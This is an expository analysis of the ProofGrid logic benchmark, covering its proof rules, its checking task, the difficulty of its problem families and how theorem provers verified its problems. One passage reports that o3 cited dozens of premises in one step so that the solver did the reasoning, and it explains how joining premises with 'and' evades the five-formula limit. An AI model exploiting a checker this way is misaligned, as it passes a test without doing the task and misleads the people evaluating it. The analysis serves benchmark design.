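Arkoudas and Batzoglou chose large steps because they thought it unrealistic and unfair to demand every detail in problems this complex. Mathematicians, they point out, also state that a claim follows and leave the reader to verify it. But large steps need a limit. Without one, a model could solve item 233 in a single line:

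$$A_8 \ \textbf{from}\ P_1, P_2, P_3, P_4, P_5, P_6, P_7, P_8.$$

The SAT solver would do all the reasoning, and the same line with different premises would solve almost any problem in the set. OpenAI models tried this before the limit existed. Arkoudas and Batzoglou report that in some of these cases, o3 cited dozens of premises in one step while describing a sensible proof strategy in words.

The five-formula rule blocks the one-line proof, but a model can get around it by joining premises with "and". For item 233 this takes two steps:

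$$
\begin{aligned}
&P_1 \land P_2 \land P_3 \land P_4 \ \textbf{from}\ P_1, P_2, P_3, P_4\\
&A_8 \ \textbf{from}\ (P_1 \land P_2 \land P_3 \land P_4), P_5, P_6, P_7, P_8
\end{aligned}
$$

Each step turns up to five formulas into one, so a problem with $N$ premises takes $\lceil (N-1)/4 \rceil$ steps, or 25 steps for 100 premises. Arkoudas and Batzoglou concede that this would work but report that they saw no model try it. They suggest preventing it with a further rule that allows at most five conjuncts (formulas joined by "and") in total across the cited formulas that represent premises.

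The 15 problems in the De Bruijn family have a simpler loophole. They have no premises, and each goal is one long conditional $p \Rightarrow q$, where $p$ is a conjunction containing all the information the proof needs. Under the rule as written, a model could assume $p$ and derive $q$ in one step that cites a single formula. The solver would accept the step because $q$ follows from $p$, and the proof would be finished. The suggested limit on conjuncts might not prevent this, because it covers premises and $p$ is an assumption. An accepted proof of one of these problems is therefore weak evidence of reasoning unless someone checks the steps.

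### Two proofs of item 233

Item 233 appears in both PL3 tasks. For the checking task, Arkoudas and Batzoglou took Vampire's resolution proof and translated it into NDL0. The translated proof assumes $\neg A_8$ and then derives 16 lemmas:

| Lemma | Formula | Cites |
|---|---|---|
| $L_1$ | $A_2$ | $P_2, P_1$ |
| $L_2$ | $A_3$ | $P_3, L_1$ |
| $L_3$ | $A_3 \Rightarrow A_7 \lor \neg A_6$ | $P_7, L_1$ |
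| $L_4$ | $\neg A_8 \Rightarrow \neg A_4 \lor \neg A_6 \lor \neg A_7 \lor \neg A_2 \lor \neg A_3$ | $P_8, P_1$ |
| $L_5$ | $A_4$ | $P_4, L_2$ |
| $L_6$ | $A_6 \Rightarrow A_7$ | $L_3, L_2$ |
| $L_7$ | $\neg A_4 \lor \neg A_7 \lor A_8 \lor \neg A_6 \lor \neg A_3$ | $L_4, L_1$ |
| $L_8$ | $A_5$ | $P_5, L_5$ |
| $L_9$ | $A_6 \Rightarrow \neg A_7 \lor A_8 \lor \neg A_3$ | $L_7, L_5$ |
| $L_{10}$ | $\neg A_2 \lor A_6$ | $P_6, L_8$ |
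| $L_{11}$ | $A_6$ | $L_{10}, L_1$ |
| $L_{12}$ | $A_7$ | $L_6, L_{11}$ |
| $L_{13}$ | $A_8 \lor \neg A_6 \lor \neg A_3$ | $L_9, L_{12}$ |
| $L_{14}$ | $A_8 \lor \neg A_3$ | $L_{13}, L_{11}$ |
| $L_{15}$ | $A_8$ | $L_{14}, L_2$ |
| $L_{16}$ | *false* | $\neg A_8, L_{15}$ |

The last step derives $A_8$ from $\neg A_8 \Rightarrow \mathit{false}$, for a total of 17 steps. The proof didn't need to go through a contradiction, because $L_{15}$ is already the goal and no lemma before $L_{16}$ uses the assumption $\neg A_8$. The proof includes that assumption because Vampire searches for refutations, and Arkoudas and Batzoglou kept the same template for every proof.

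They also give a direct proof with eight steps:

| Step | Formula | Cites |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $A_2$ | $P_1, P_2$ |
| 2 | $A_3$ | $A_2, P_3$ |
| 3 | $A_4$ | $A_3, P_4$ |
| 4 | $A_5$ | $A_4, P_5$ |
| 5 | $A_6$ | $A_2, A_5, P_6$ |
| 6 | $A_7$ | $A_6, A_2, A_3, P_7$ |
| 7 | $\neg A_6 \lor \neg A_7 \lor A_8$ | $A_1, A_2, A_3, A_4, P_8$ |
| 8 | $A_8$ | step 7, $A_6, A_7$ |

The five-formula rule explains step 7. $P_8$ has six conditions, so using it in a single step would mean citing seven formulas. The proof instead removes four of the conditions in step 7 and deals with the other two in step 8.

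GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Grok-4 all wrote exactly this proof. GPT-5.1 found a correct but much longer one. Arkoudas and Batzoglou say that the four models did better than Vampire in the sense that their proof is shorter and more elegant. It is easier to read, but most of the difference in length comes from the larger steps that NDL0 allows. Step 6, for instance, cites three facts and a rule, and resolution would need three steps to cancel the three conditions. Counted this way, the eight steps amount to $1+1+1+1+2+3+4+2 = 15$ resolution steps, the same number that Vampire needed to reach $A_8$, before the superfluous contradiction.

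The shortest proof takes two steps, not eight. A model could derive $A_1 \land A_2 \land A_3 \land A_4$ from the first four premises, and then $A_8$ from that conjunction and the other four. No proof can be shorter, because all eight premises are needed and one step can cite only five. This proof looks like ordinary reasoning, but it has the same structure as the trick of joining premises together. The checker accepts both, so the number of steps in an accepted proof is a poor measure of how much work the model did.

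### Reasoning depth

Arkoudas and Batzoglou define a proof's reasoning depth by drawing the proof as a graph. Each premise and lemma is a node, and an arrow runs from every cited formula to the formula derived from it. A final arrow runs from the last lemma to a node for *false*. The reasoning depth is the number of arrows on the longest path from a premise to *false*.

The translated Vampire proof of item 233 has a depth of 12, along the path

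$$P_1 \to L_1 \to L_2 \to L_5 \to L_8 \to L_{10} \to L_{11} \to L_{12} \to L_{13} \to L_{14} \to L_{15} \to L_{16} \to \mathit{false}.$$

Lemmas such as $L_3$ and $L_4$ are not on this path, so they add to the proof's length but not to its depth. Depth is the number of results that must be proved one after another, while length is the total number of results.

Proofs of the same problem can differ in depth. If we count arrows up to $A_8$, the eight-step proof has a depth of seven and the two-step proof a depth of two. Arkoudas and Batzoglou therefore report depths only for the checking task, where the proof is fixed. They note that a model writing its own proof may find a shallower or deeper one.

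In the conference paper, Arkoudas and Batzoglou contrast ProofGrid's chains of dozens of steps with FLD, a benchmark of deductions in template-based English with a maximum depth of eight. Some PL3 proofs are no doubt much deeper than that, but the numbers are comparable only if a step involves about the same amount of reasoning in both benchmarks.

### Turning solutions into a checking task

In PL3-PC, a model reads an NDL0 proof and decides whether it is correct. If the proof is incorrect, the model must identify the first faulty line and describe the error. If the error is a conclusion that does not follow from the cited formulas, the model must also give a counterexample, an assignment that makes those formulas true and the conclusion false.

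ProofGrid started with 300 correct proofs translated from the output of theorem provers. A program then made random changes that kept them correct. Sometimes it replaced the name of a cited formula with the formula itself, so that the model has to check that the formula is available at that point. It also added irrelevant formulas to some citations, which keeps the step correct because a conclusion that follows from some formulas still follows when more are added. In item 233, for example, such changes could turn "$A_6$ **from** $L_{10}, L_1$" into "$A_6$ **from** $(\neg A_2 \lor A_6), L_1, P_3$".

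Arkoudas and Batzoglou then corrupted 53 of the proofs, for instance by negating the conclusion of a step. If $L_{11}$ were $\neg A_6$ instead of $A_6$, it would no longer follow from $\neg A_2 \lor A_6$ and $A_2$, and setting both variables to true would give a counterexample. A SAT solver confirmed that every corrupted step was wrong. The check mattered because a negated conclusion could still follow if the cited formulas contradicted each other.

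PL3-PC problems generally keep only the premises that the proof uses, so the model doesn't have to search through irrelevant premises as it does in PL3-PW. It still has to ignore irrelevant formulas within individual steps. Most of the proofs are also flat, with few assumptions nested inside others. The model mainly has to look up earlier formulas and check dozens or hundreds of small inferences.

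The shortest proof has 11 steps, the median is 71.5 and the longest has 825. About 95 per cent have at most 150 steps, and all the longer ones belong to the De Bruijn family. Arkoudas and Batzoglou used larger De Bruijn instances here than in PL3-PW because the proofs of the smallest ones were too easy to check. Some of these proofs are far longer than PL3-PW's 300-step limit, but that is less of a problem here because the model only has to read the proof, not write it.

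Of the 300 proofs, 247 are correct, so a model that approved every proof would judge 82 per cent of them correctly without checking any. The conference version did not yet include corrupted proofs, so the same model would have been right every time. Arkoudas and Batzoglou therefore also score the 53 corrupted proofs separately, and a model earns credit there only if it finds the faulty step.

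## Why ProofGrid's eight problem families are hard in general

The 300 proof-writing problems in PL3-PW come from eight families, all of which Arkoudas and Batzoglou describe as challenging. For some families, mathematicians have proved that resolution refutations must become exponentially long as the instances grow, but other families have short refutations at every size.

| Family | Problems | Do large instances need long resolution proofs? |
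|---|---|---|
| Subset cardinality | 70 | Yes, if the graph behind the formula is an expander |
| Graph colouring | 70 | Yes for some graphs, but not if a small part of the graph is already uncolourable |
| Tseitin | 60 | Yes, if the graph is an expander |
| Simple pebbling | 40 | No |
| Relativized pigeonhole | 30 | Yes, if the numbers of pigeons and holes both grow |
| De Bruijn | 15 | No |
| Pyramid pebbling | 10 | No |
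| Counting principle | 5 | Yes in a direct encoding, if the number of blocks grows |

A graph is a set of nodes, some of which are joined by edges. An expander is a graph that has few edges per node, but in which no large group of nodes is nearly cut off from the rest. The three families with a plain "no" contain 65 of the 300 problems.

### The CNFgen generator

ProofGrid's simple pebbling and subset-cardinality formulas come from the program CNFgen. *CNFgen*, by Lauria, Elffers and colleagues, presents the program as a source of formulas from research on proof length, intended mainly for testing SAT solvers. Users can choose any size, so the same construction yields both tiny instances and ones that no solver can handle.

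Lauria and colleagues criticized existing solver benchmarks because many standard test formulas have no short resolution proof. A solver that searches for resolution proofs is bound to fail on the large ones, so its failure is little evidence of how well it searches. The same criticism applies to tests of language models. They were more interested in how solvers perform when a short proof exists. Many of the CNFgen formulas in the 2016 SAT Competition had extremely short resolution proofs, and even the best solvers failed on many of them. A proof can therefore be hard to find even when a cap on proof length guarantees that it is short enough to write.

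### Pigeons with a stop on the way

The ordinary pigeonhole formula encodes the claim that $m$ pigeons fit into $n$ holes, with $m > n$. It has one clause per pigeon, which requires the pigeon to be in some hole, and one clause for each hole and pair of pigeons, which prevents the two from sharing that hole. A person can refute the formula by counting, but resolution cannot express "there are more pigeons than holes" in a single clause, and this makes its refutations very long.

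Haken (1985), in *The intractability of resolution*, proved that no polynomial bounds the length of the shortest resolution refutations of pigeonhole formulas. Nordström (2015), in *On the Interplay Between Proof Complexity and SAT Solving*, explains that refuting the formula for $n+1$ pigeons and $n$ holes takes at least $2^{cn}$ steps for some constant $c > 0$ once $n$ is large. Refutations remain long even with more pigeons. Raz, in *P ≠ NP, Propositional Proof Complexity, and Resolution Lower Bounds*, reports a lower bound of roughly $2^{n^{1/3}}$ for $n$ holes and any number of pigeons. Similar bounds hold when each pigeon may use only a few of the holes, according to *Exponential Resolution Lower Bounds for Weak Pigeonhole Principle and Perfect Matching Formulas* (2019).

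Haken also notes that extended resolution, which lets a proof introduce new variables as abbreviations, has refutations of polynomial length for the same formulas.

ProofGrid uses a relativized version, in which each pigeon stops at one of $t$ resting places before flying on to a hole. The variable $p_{i,k}$ means that pigeon $i$ rests at place $k$, and $q_{k,j}$ means that the pigeon at place $k$ flies to hole $j$. The formula has four groups of constraints:

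- Every pigeon has a resting place.
- No two pigeons share a resting place.
- Every occupied resting place leads to some hole.
- No two resting places lead to the same hole.

The informal argument still relies on counting. If there are more pigeons than resting places, two pigeons must share a resting place, and the same is true of holes.

Atserias, Lauria and Nordström (2014), in *Narrow Proofs May Be Maximally Long*, worked out how long refutations of such formulas have to be. They took $k$ pigeons, $t$ resting places and $k-1$ holes, with clauses of at most three parts. If $k$ is at most $t/(4\log t)$, the length $L$ of the shortest refutation satisfies

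$$c_1 \cdot \frac{t^{\,k-1}}{(4k\log t)^k} \;\leq\; L \;\leq\; c_2 \cdot k^k\, t^k$$

for some constants $c_1$ and $c_2$. The number of pigeons appears in the exponent. With four pigeons, the length grows no faster than $t^4$, so adding resting places makes the proof longer without ever making it exponentially long. Exponential growth requires more pigeons and more holes.

The formula that Atserias and colleagues studied has extra variables that ProofGrid's version lacks, but ProofGrid's version also needs long proofs. If there are at least as many resting places as pigeons, we can put pigeon 1 at place 1, pigeon 2 at place 2 and so on, and leave the other places empty and unconnected to any hole. The remaining constraints are exactly the ordinary pigeonhole formula for $m$ pigeons and $n$ holes. Fixing variables never lengthens the shortest refutation, so the relativized formula needs at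 least as many steps as the ordinary one, and Haken's bound applies.

None of this makes a small instance hard. The encoding printed in the ProofGrid paper has

$$m + t\binom{m}{2} + mt + n\binom{t}{2}$$

clauses, one term for each group of constraints. The following sizes are calculated from that formula:

| Pigeons | Resting places | Holes | Variables | Clauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 9 |
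| 3 | 3 | 2 | 15 | 27 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 28 | 62 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 45 | 120 |
| 11 | 11 | 10 | 231 | 1,287 |

The largest instance in this sequence that fits under the usual cap of 100 clauses has four pigeons and three holes. Haken's theorem describes what happens as the number of holes goes to infinity, so it gives no useful figure for an instance this small.

### An error in the pigeonhole condition

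Arkoudas and Batzoglou state that the relativized formula is satisfiable if and only if $m \leq t \leq n$, which requires at least as many holes as resting places. This condition is too strict. With one pigeon, two resting places and one hole, the pigeon can rest at place 1 and fly to the hole while place 2 stays empty. Setting $p_{1,1}$ and $q_{1,1}$ to true and the other two variables to false satisfies every constraint, although $t = 2$ is greater than $n = 1$.

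The correct condition for satisfiability is $m \leq t$ and $m \leq n$. If both inequalities hold, pigeon $i$ can go to place $i$ and then to hole $i$, and the remaining places need no hole. Conversely, if the formula is satisfiable, the pigeons occupy at least $m$ different places, each of which needs its own hole, so both inequalities must hold.

The error probably comes from CNFgen's documentation, which gives the same incorrect condition. It matters because Arkoudas and Batzoglou suggest generating unsatisfiable instances by choosing sizes that violate the inequality. Three pigeons, four resting places and three holes violate it, but the resulting formula is satisfiable. Their worked example, with two pigeons, two places and one hole, is unsatisfiable because it has more pigeons than holes. The mistake should not have put an unsolvable problem into the benchmark, since each problem also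 needed a proof from a theorem prover, and a sound prover cannot refute a satisfiable set of formulas.

### Dividing a set into equal blocks

A counting-principle formula asserts that $M$ elements can be divided into blocks of exactly $p$ elements each. This is possible only when $p$ divides $M$, so seven people cannot split into pairs. CNFgen's documentation gives the same definition. ProofGrid's definition sets the number of blocks to $M/p$, which is not a whole number exactly when the formula is meant to be unsatisfiable, so the real formulas must use a rounded number.

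These formulas contain a pigeonhole problem. If seven people must form three pairs, then once each pair has one person, four people remain for three places. In general, $M = pn + r$ elements must form $n$ blocks of size $p$, where $r$ is between 1 and $p-1$. Once each block has $p-1$ elements, $n+r$ elements remain for $n$ places. The remaining constraints require every element to take exactly one place and every place to get exactly one element. Nordström reports that the pigeonhole formula still needs exponentially long refutations with these additional constraints, so the counting formula does too as $n$ grows with $p$ fixed.

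That argument works for an encoding whose only variables represent which element is in which block. Many standard encodings of "exactly $p$ of these are true" add variables to keep running totals. Extra variables can shorten proofs, as in extended resolution, so the bound does not necessarily hold for every encoding.

### Adding up parities

A Tseitin formula has one variable for each edge of a graph and a label, 0 or 1, on each node. It requires the number of true edges at each node to be odd if the label is 1 and even if it is 0. The labels are chosen to have an odd sum, so satisfying all of them would make the total number of true edges, added up over all nodes, odd. But this total counts each true edge twice, once at each end, so it is always even and no assignment can satisfy the formula.

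ProofGrid's paper illustrates this with four nodes and five edges. It gives each node a variable of its own, defined by the edges that meet there:

$$
\begin{aligned}
A &\Leftrightarrow x_1 \oplus x_2 \oplus x_5, & B &\Leftrightarrow x_1 \oplus x_3,\\
C &\Leftrightarrow x_2 \oplus x_4, & D &\Leftrightarrow x_3 \oplus x_4 \oplus x_5.
\end{aligned}
$$

The symbol $\oplus$ means "exclusive or", and a chain of variables joined by it is true when an odd number of them are true. Every $x_i$ appears twice on the right, so $A \oplus B \oplus C \oplus D$ is always false. Therefore, $A$ cannot be true while $B$, $C$ and $D$ are all false.

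Arkoudas and Batzoglou describe the goal of these problems as the negation of a conjunction of an odd number of node variables. Taken literally, such a formula does not always follow from the definitions. For example, $\neg A$ does not follow, because $A$ and $B$ are both true when only $x_1$ is true. The conjunction must also include the negations of the other node variables, as in $\neg(A \land \neg B \land \neg C \land \neg D)$.

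Tseitin proved in 1970 that regular resolution needs exponentially long proofs, according to a review of *The intractability of resolution* (1985). Regular resolution is a restricted form in which no line of derivation cancels the same variable twice. The question remained open for unrestricted resolution until Haken proved the same result with pigeonhole formulas. Urquhart showed in 1987 that Tseitin formulas are even harder. When they are built on expanders with a bounded number of edges per node, the shortest refutation has at least $2^{cN}$ steps, where $N$ is the size of the formula. Haken's bound is weaker, at $2^{cN^{1/3}}$ in terms of $N$, because a pigeonhole formula with $n$ holes has a size of about $n^3$.

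We can see why Urquhart's theorem requires an expander by trying to carry out the parity argument in clauses. Combining the constraints for a group of nodes cancels every edge inside the group and leaves a parity constraint on the edges that lead out of it. Stating the parity of $k$ variables takes $2^{k-1}$ clauses. In a long, narrow grid, we can add nodes to the group from left to right so that only a few edges ever lead out of it. In an expander, any group containing about half the nodes has a number of outgoing edges proportional to the size of the graph, so the argument passes through a constraint that takes exponentially many clauses to write. This shows where the obvious strategy fails, but proving the theorem also requires ruling out every other strategy.

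Tseitin formulas are easy for a program that can treat their constraints as linear equations. In *Long Proofs of (Seemingly) Simple Formulas*, Mikša and Nordström ran SAT solvers on Tseitin formulas from random graphs with three edges at each node. With Gaussian elimination turned on, the solver Lingeling solved even the largest formulas in under a second.

The four-node example is far too small for any of this to matter. In the standard encoding, a node with $d$ edges contributes $2^{d-1}$ clauses, so the example has $4 + 2 + 2 + 4 = 12$ clauses, and a truth table for its five edge variables has 32 rows. With three edges per node, a cap of 100 clauses would allow at most 24 nodes and 36 edges in this encoding. ProofGrid's additional node variables would make the limit tighter.

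### Majorities that cannot both exist

Subset-cardinality formulas use a bipartite graph, which has left nodes, right nodes, and edges only between the two sides. Each variable represents whether one edge is selected. At least half of the edges at every left node must be selected, and at most half of the edges at every right node can be.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou attribute the contradiction to the left wanting many selected edges and the right wanting few. But "at least half" and "at most half" are compatible if exactly half are selected. In the version that Mikša and Nordström analyse, one additional edge makes the difference. There are $n$ nodes on each side with four edges each, and then one more edge is added, so one node on each side has five. The left side now requires at least

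$$2(n-1) + 3 = 2n+1$$

selected edges, because at least half of five means at least three. The right side allows at most $2(n-1) + 2 = 2n$. For a person who sees the graph, this settles the matter at any size.

Mikša and Nordström proved that resolution needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps if the graph, before the additional edge, expands well enough. This means that every set containing up to some fixed fraction of the left nodes has more than two and a half times as many neighbours on the right as members. Random graphs of this kind almost always meet the condition when $n$ is large.

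The proof reduces the formula to a pigeonhole problem. The original graph has a matching that pairs each left node with its own right node. The proof selects all the matching edges and the additional edge, and rejects the other edges of the right node that has five. Each left node then needs at least one more edge from the three or fewer it has left, and each of the other $n-1$ right nodes can have at most one more. The left nodes are now $n$ pigeons and these right nodes are $n-1$ holes, with at most three holes available to each pigeon. Mikša and Nordström show that this restricted pigeonhole formula needs exponentially long refutations when the graph is an expander, so the original formula does too.

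Solvers also struggled with these formulas in practice. With a limit of one hour per instance, random instances became infeasible at slightly more than 100 variables, well before random 3-SAT formulas did. Surprisingly, the most difficult instances came from highly regular graphs, where each left node connects to the right nodes at the same fixed distances. Those instances have refutations of polynomial length, but the usual search methods were failing to find them. A solver that chose its variables in an order suited to the pattern was much faster. Sat4j, which can recognise and reason about constraints such as "at least two of these four", solved a well-known challenge formula with 105 variables in less than a second.

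We can estimate how far ProofGrid stays below that level. "At least two of four" takes four clauses, one for each group of three edges, and "at least three of five" takes ten. The whole formula has

$$2\,\bigl(4(n-1) + 10\bigr) = 8n + 12$$

clauses and $4n+1$ variables. The 105-variable challenge has $n = 26$ and 220 clauses. A cap of 100 clauses allows $n = 11$ and 45 variables. The actual instances may use other graphs or an encoding with additional variables, in which case the limit would differ.

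### Bounds on resolution do not bind NDL0

These lower bounds all concern proofs in which every line is a clause, but a line in NDL0 can be any propositional formula, as long as the SAT solver accepts the step.

A model can therefore avoid the bottleneck in the Tseitin argument by writing the parity of many edges as a nested chain of "if and only if", whose length grows linearly with the number of edges rather than exponentially. It can then combine each node's constraint with the running total in one step, so a proof for a graph with 24 nodes needs about two dozen steps, although each step still has to pass the solver's check.

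No family is hard for NDL0 in terms of the number of steps, because joining premises with "and" keeps any proof short. This trick moves the work into the solver, whose running time may explode on large instances. So a theorem like Haken's or Urquhart's predicts that a theorem prover restricted to resolution will fail on large members of a family, but not that a language model must. Such theorems are therefore most relevant to ProofGrid's construction, in which resolution provers had to find a proof of every problem.

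### Families with short proofs at every size

The 40 simple pebbling problems are chains of rules like item 233. Researchers describe them using a game in which a player places pebbles on the nodes of a network, and a node can receive a pebble once all the nodes it depends on have one. The informal proof follows the network's arrows. In clause form, every clause has at most one variable without a negation. Nordström notes that such formulas, called Horn formulas, are as easy as possible for resolution by every usual measure. A solver only has to keep drawing forced conclusions. ProofGrid's rewriting of the rules changes neither the clauses nor the length of the proof.

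The ten pyramid problems add choices to the same idea. The nodes form a pyramid with $h+1$ tasks in the bottom row, one fewer in each row above, and a single task at the top. Every task above the bottom row depends on the two tasks directly below it. Each task can be completed in either of two ways, so "task $D$ is complete" becomes $d_1 \lor d_2$. If task $B$ depends on $D$ and $E$, four rules cover the combinations:

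$$d_i \land e_j \Rightarrow b_1 \lor b_2 \qquad (i, j \in \{1, 2\}).$$

The goal is to show that the top task can be completed.

One way to do this is to consider every combination of choices in the bottom row. At height 10 there are 11 tasks in that row and $2^{11} = 2{,}048$ combinations. A better way works upwards and proves one lemma per task, after which it no longer matters how the tasks below were completed. Two NDL0 steps are enough for each lemma:

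$$
\begin{aligned}
&e_1 \Rightarrow b_1 \lor b_2 \ \ \textbf{from}\ \ d_1 \lor d_2,\ \ d_1 \land e_1 \Rightarrow b_1 \lor b_2,\ \ d_2 \land e_1 \Rightarrow b_1 \lor b_2\\
&b_1 \lor b_2 \ \ \textbf{from}\ \ e_1 \Rightarrow b_1 \lor b_2,\ \ e_1 \lor e_2,\ \ d_1 \lor d_2,\\
&\qquad\qquad\qquad d_1 \land e_2 \Rightarrow b_1 \lor b_2,\ \ d_2 \land e_2 \Rightarrow b_1 \lor b_2
\end{aligned}
$$

A pyramid of height 10 has 55 tasks above the bottom row, so the whole proof takes about 110 steps. The proof is this short because it reuses lemmas. Most tasks support two tasks above them, so a prover that had to derive a lemma again for each use would carry out at least 1,023 derivations instead of 55.

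Pyramids also show that the clause cap is not always a reliable guide to a problem's difficulty. A pyramid of height $h$ has $h+1$ clauses for the bottom row and four for each of the $h(h+1)/2$ tasks above it, for a total of $(h+1)(2h+1)$. That is 91 clauses at height 6 and 231 at height 10, so the tallest pyramids are among the few problems that exceed 100 clauses. A prover that can combine only two clauses at a time takes six resolution steps per task with the same bottom-up method. At height 10 that is 330 steps, slightly over the 300-step limit, though provers with rules that combine several clauses at once need fewer.

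Six steps per task are enough at any height, so the length of the shortest refutation grows only in proportion to the size of the pyramid. Theorists value pebbling formulas mainly for studying how much memory a proof needs. Nordström explains that if each variable is replaced with the exclusive or of two new ones, the refutations stay short, but for some networks a prover has to keep a very large number of clauses in memory at once.

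The 15 De Bruijn problems concern a ring of statements $A_1, \dots, A_n$, where $n$ is odd. Let $q$ be the conjunction of all of them. The premise is that $q$ holds if any two neighbours in the ring have the same truth value, and the goal is $q$. The goal follows because at least one pair of neighbours must have the same value. If all neighbours differed, the values would alternate around the ring, but when $n$ is odd, this gives $A_n$ the same value as its neighbour $A_1$. When $n$ is even, the values can alternate all the way round, so the formula is not valid.

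A resolution proof can follow the same route. It proves each statement $A_k$ by assuming that it is false. Then $q$ is false too, so neighbours must differ, and going round the ring leads to a contradiction after $n-1$ steps. Doing this for all $n$ statements and then contradicting the negated goal takes $n(n-1) + n = n^2$ steps, or 25 for a ring of five. With an extra variable for $q$, the length grows only in proportion to $n$. Arkoudas and Batzoglou value the family for a different reason. Its NDL0 proofs nest assumptions many levels deep, and a model has to keep track of which are still in force.

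### When a small part of a graph gives the answer

Nordström lists graph colouring among the problems for which researchers have proved strong lower bounds on resolution proofs. But those bounds cannot hold for every graph that lacks a three-colouring, because some graphs have a very simple obstacle to one.

The simplest obstruction to three-coloring a graph is a four-clique, four nodes that are all joined to one another, as in item 144. Its 22 clauses are the same as those of the pigeonhole problem with four pigeons and three holes, which CNFgen's documentation prints as an example. A refutation can use only those clauses, so its length need not grow with the graph.

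ProofGrid's graphs are likely to contain such groups. They typically have at most ten nodes, and the program that builds them joins each pair of nodes with a probability chosen between 0.6 and 0.9. Ten nodes contain 210 groups of four, and a group is a four-clique if all six of its pairs are joined. At the lowest probability, the expected number of four-cliques is

$$\binom{10}{4} \times 0.6^6 = 210 \times 0.0467 \approx 9.8.$$

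At 0.9, the average number of four-cliques is about 112. These averages cover all random graphs of that size, including the three-colourable ones that ProofGrid later discards. Discarding those can only raise the average, because none of them contains a four-clique.

Making the graphs larger in the same way would not restore the difficulty. If each pair of nodes is joined with a fixed probability, the expected number of four-cliques grows roughly as the fourth power of the number of nodes, reaching about 226 for 20 nodes at a probability of 0.6. Almost every large graph generated this way therefore contains a four-clique, which gives a refutation of fixed length. Long refutations would require graphs with far fewer edges per node, in which every small part can be coloured even though the whole graph cannot.

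Some small graphs without a four-clique also need a fourth colour. Suppose a sixth node is joined to every node in a ring of five. The ring needs three colours, so the sixth node needs a fourth. That argument is still short, since it involves six nodes and, in the simplest encoding, 36 clauses. Arkoudas and Batzoglou estimated the difficulty of each graph by counting the recursive calls that an exhaustive colouring program made. That count leaves out the work of recovering the graph from the formulas, which a model has to do first.

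## How three theorem provers checked that the ProofGrid problems are solvable

Arkoudas and Batzoglou ran three theorem provers, Prover9, Vampire and SPASS, on the PL3-PW problems and required at least one of them to find a proof of fewer than 300 steps. If $L$ is the length of the proof that a prover finds, and is infinite when it finds none, the condition is

$$\min(L_{\text{Prover9}},\, L_{\text{Vampire}},\, L_{\text{SPASS}}) < 300.$$

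ProofGrid used three provers because provers can find proofs of very different lengths for the same result. Prover9 usually found the shortest proofs and SPASS the longest. With SPASS alone, the same limit on proof length might have excluded more problems, even though they would have been no harder.

### Why the step counts differ

Part of the difference comes from the search. A prover derives new clauses in an order that depends on its settings and normally stops at the first refutation it reaches, so the same prover can find a longer or shorter proof under different settings.

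The length of a refutation also depends on the inference rules. Binary resolution combines two clauses at a time, while hyperresolution can cancel all the negated variables of a clause in one step. In item 233, the last rule in the chain has six conditions, which binary resolution removes in six steps and hyperresolution in one. The whole refutation takes 16 steps with binary resolution and 8 with hyperresolution.

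For a tall pyramid, this can decide whether the problem passes. The bottom-up proof for a pyramid of height 10 takes about 330 binary steps, but hyperresolution needs only four steps for each of the 55 upper tasks. If $b$ is short for $b_1 \lor b_2$, the steps are:

| Rule used | Combined with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $d_1 \land e_1 \Rightarrow b$ | $d_1 \lor d_2$ and $e_1 \lor e_2$ | $d_2 \lor e_2 \lor b$ |
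| $d_2 \land e_1 \Rightarrow b$ | $d_2 \lor e_2 \lor b$ and $e_1 \lor e_2$ | $e_2 \lor b$ |
| $d_1 \land e_2 \Rightarrow b$ | $d_1 \lor d_2$ and $e_2 \lor b$ | $d_2 \lor b$ |
| $d_2 \land e_2 \Rightarrow b$ | $d_2 \lor b$ and $e_2 \lor b$ | $b$ |

That makes about 220 steps. The same argument exceeds the limit when written in one prover's rules but is well within it when written in another's.

### What a found proof certifies

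A correct proof shows that the goal follows from the premises, so the task is possible and any answer to the contrary is wrong. On item 12, GPT-5.2 wrote no proof. It replied that the goal did not follow and gave an assignment that supposedly made every premise true and the goal false. Since a prover had found a proof, that assignment must make at least one premise false, and the model deserved no credit.

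Any proof that a prover finds also sets an upper bound on the length of the shortest proof. If a prover finds a 120-step proof, the shortest has at most 120 steps but could have only 20. To establish the minimum, one would have to rule out every shorter proof, which an ordinary proof search does not do.

The bound applies only loosely to NDL0, the language in which models write their proofs. Item 233 took 16 binary steps but can be proved in two NDL0 steps. A single hyperresolution step, however, can become several NDL0 steps. The step that removes six conditions combines seven formulas, two more than NDL0 allows. For the pyramid problems, Arkoudas and Batzoglou also wrote a program that produces NDL0 proofs directly by the bottom-up method, so those problems have known NDL0 solutions.

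As the CNFgen experiments showed, a short proof can still be hard to find. If all three provers failed to find such a proof, the problem could not enter PL3-PW, so the benchmark cannot test whether a model can prove something that all three provers cannot.

### Agreement between provers and checking a proof

If several provers find proofs of the same goal, it is less likely that a bug in one of them produced a false result. But ProofGrid's rule required only one proof. Agreement would also not reveal a mistake made before the provers start, for example by a program that translates the problem for all three. An independent check instead uses a separate program to test every step of a single proof.

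This requires a proof format that records where each line came from. Many provers use the format of TPTP (Thousands of Problems for Theorem Provers), a library of test problems with its own formal language. The fifth line of the proof about Ana's meeting could look like this:

```
cnf(line5, plain, (b | c),
    inference(resolution, [status(thm)], [line1, line2])).
```

The line gives a name, a role, the derived clause, the inference rule and the parents, which are the earlier lines used. The entry `status(thm)` means the clause is supposed to follow from its parents. A checker can confirm that both parents exist, that the proof is not circular, and that it ends in a contradiction. It can then use a different prover to check whether $b \lor c$ follows from lines 1 and 2.

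ProoVer, a competition for programs that check proofs, was first held in July 2026. Its rules (*Proof Structure*) allow a checker to call an outside prover on a single step and its premises, but not to prove the whole conjecture again. Without that ban, a checker could accept a faulty proof simply because the theorem was true. According to the announcement, *ProoVer-2026* (2026), each checker had to judge 50 valid proofs and 50 with deliberate errors, in 30 seconds each.

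CASC, the annual world championship for theorem provers, also discourages overly large proof steps, like NDL0's five-formula rule. *Proceedings of the 13th IJCAR ATP System Competition (CASC-J13)* (Sutcliffe, 2026) introduces a measure called granularity, the largest number of parents of any inference in a proof. Granularity is 2 for a binary resolution proof and at most 5 for an NDL0 proof. CASC sets no fixed maximum, but its panel considers granularity when deciding whether steps are "reasonably fine-grained". Researchers are still debating such standards, and the announced question for TPTP's *The 15th TPTP Tea Party* (2026) was what makes a proof acceptable.

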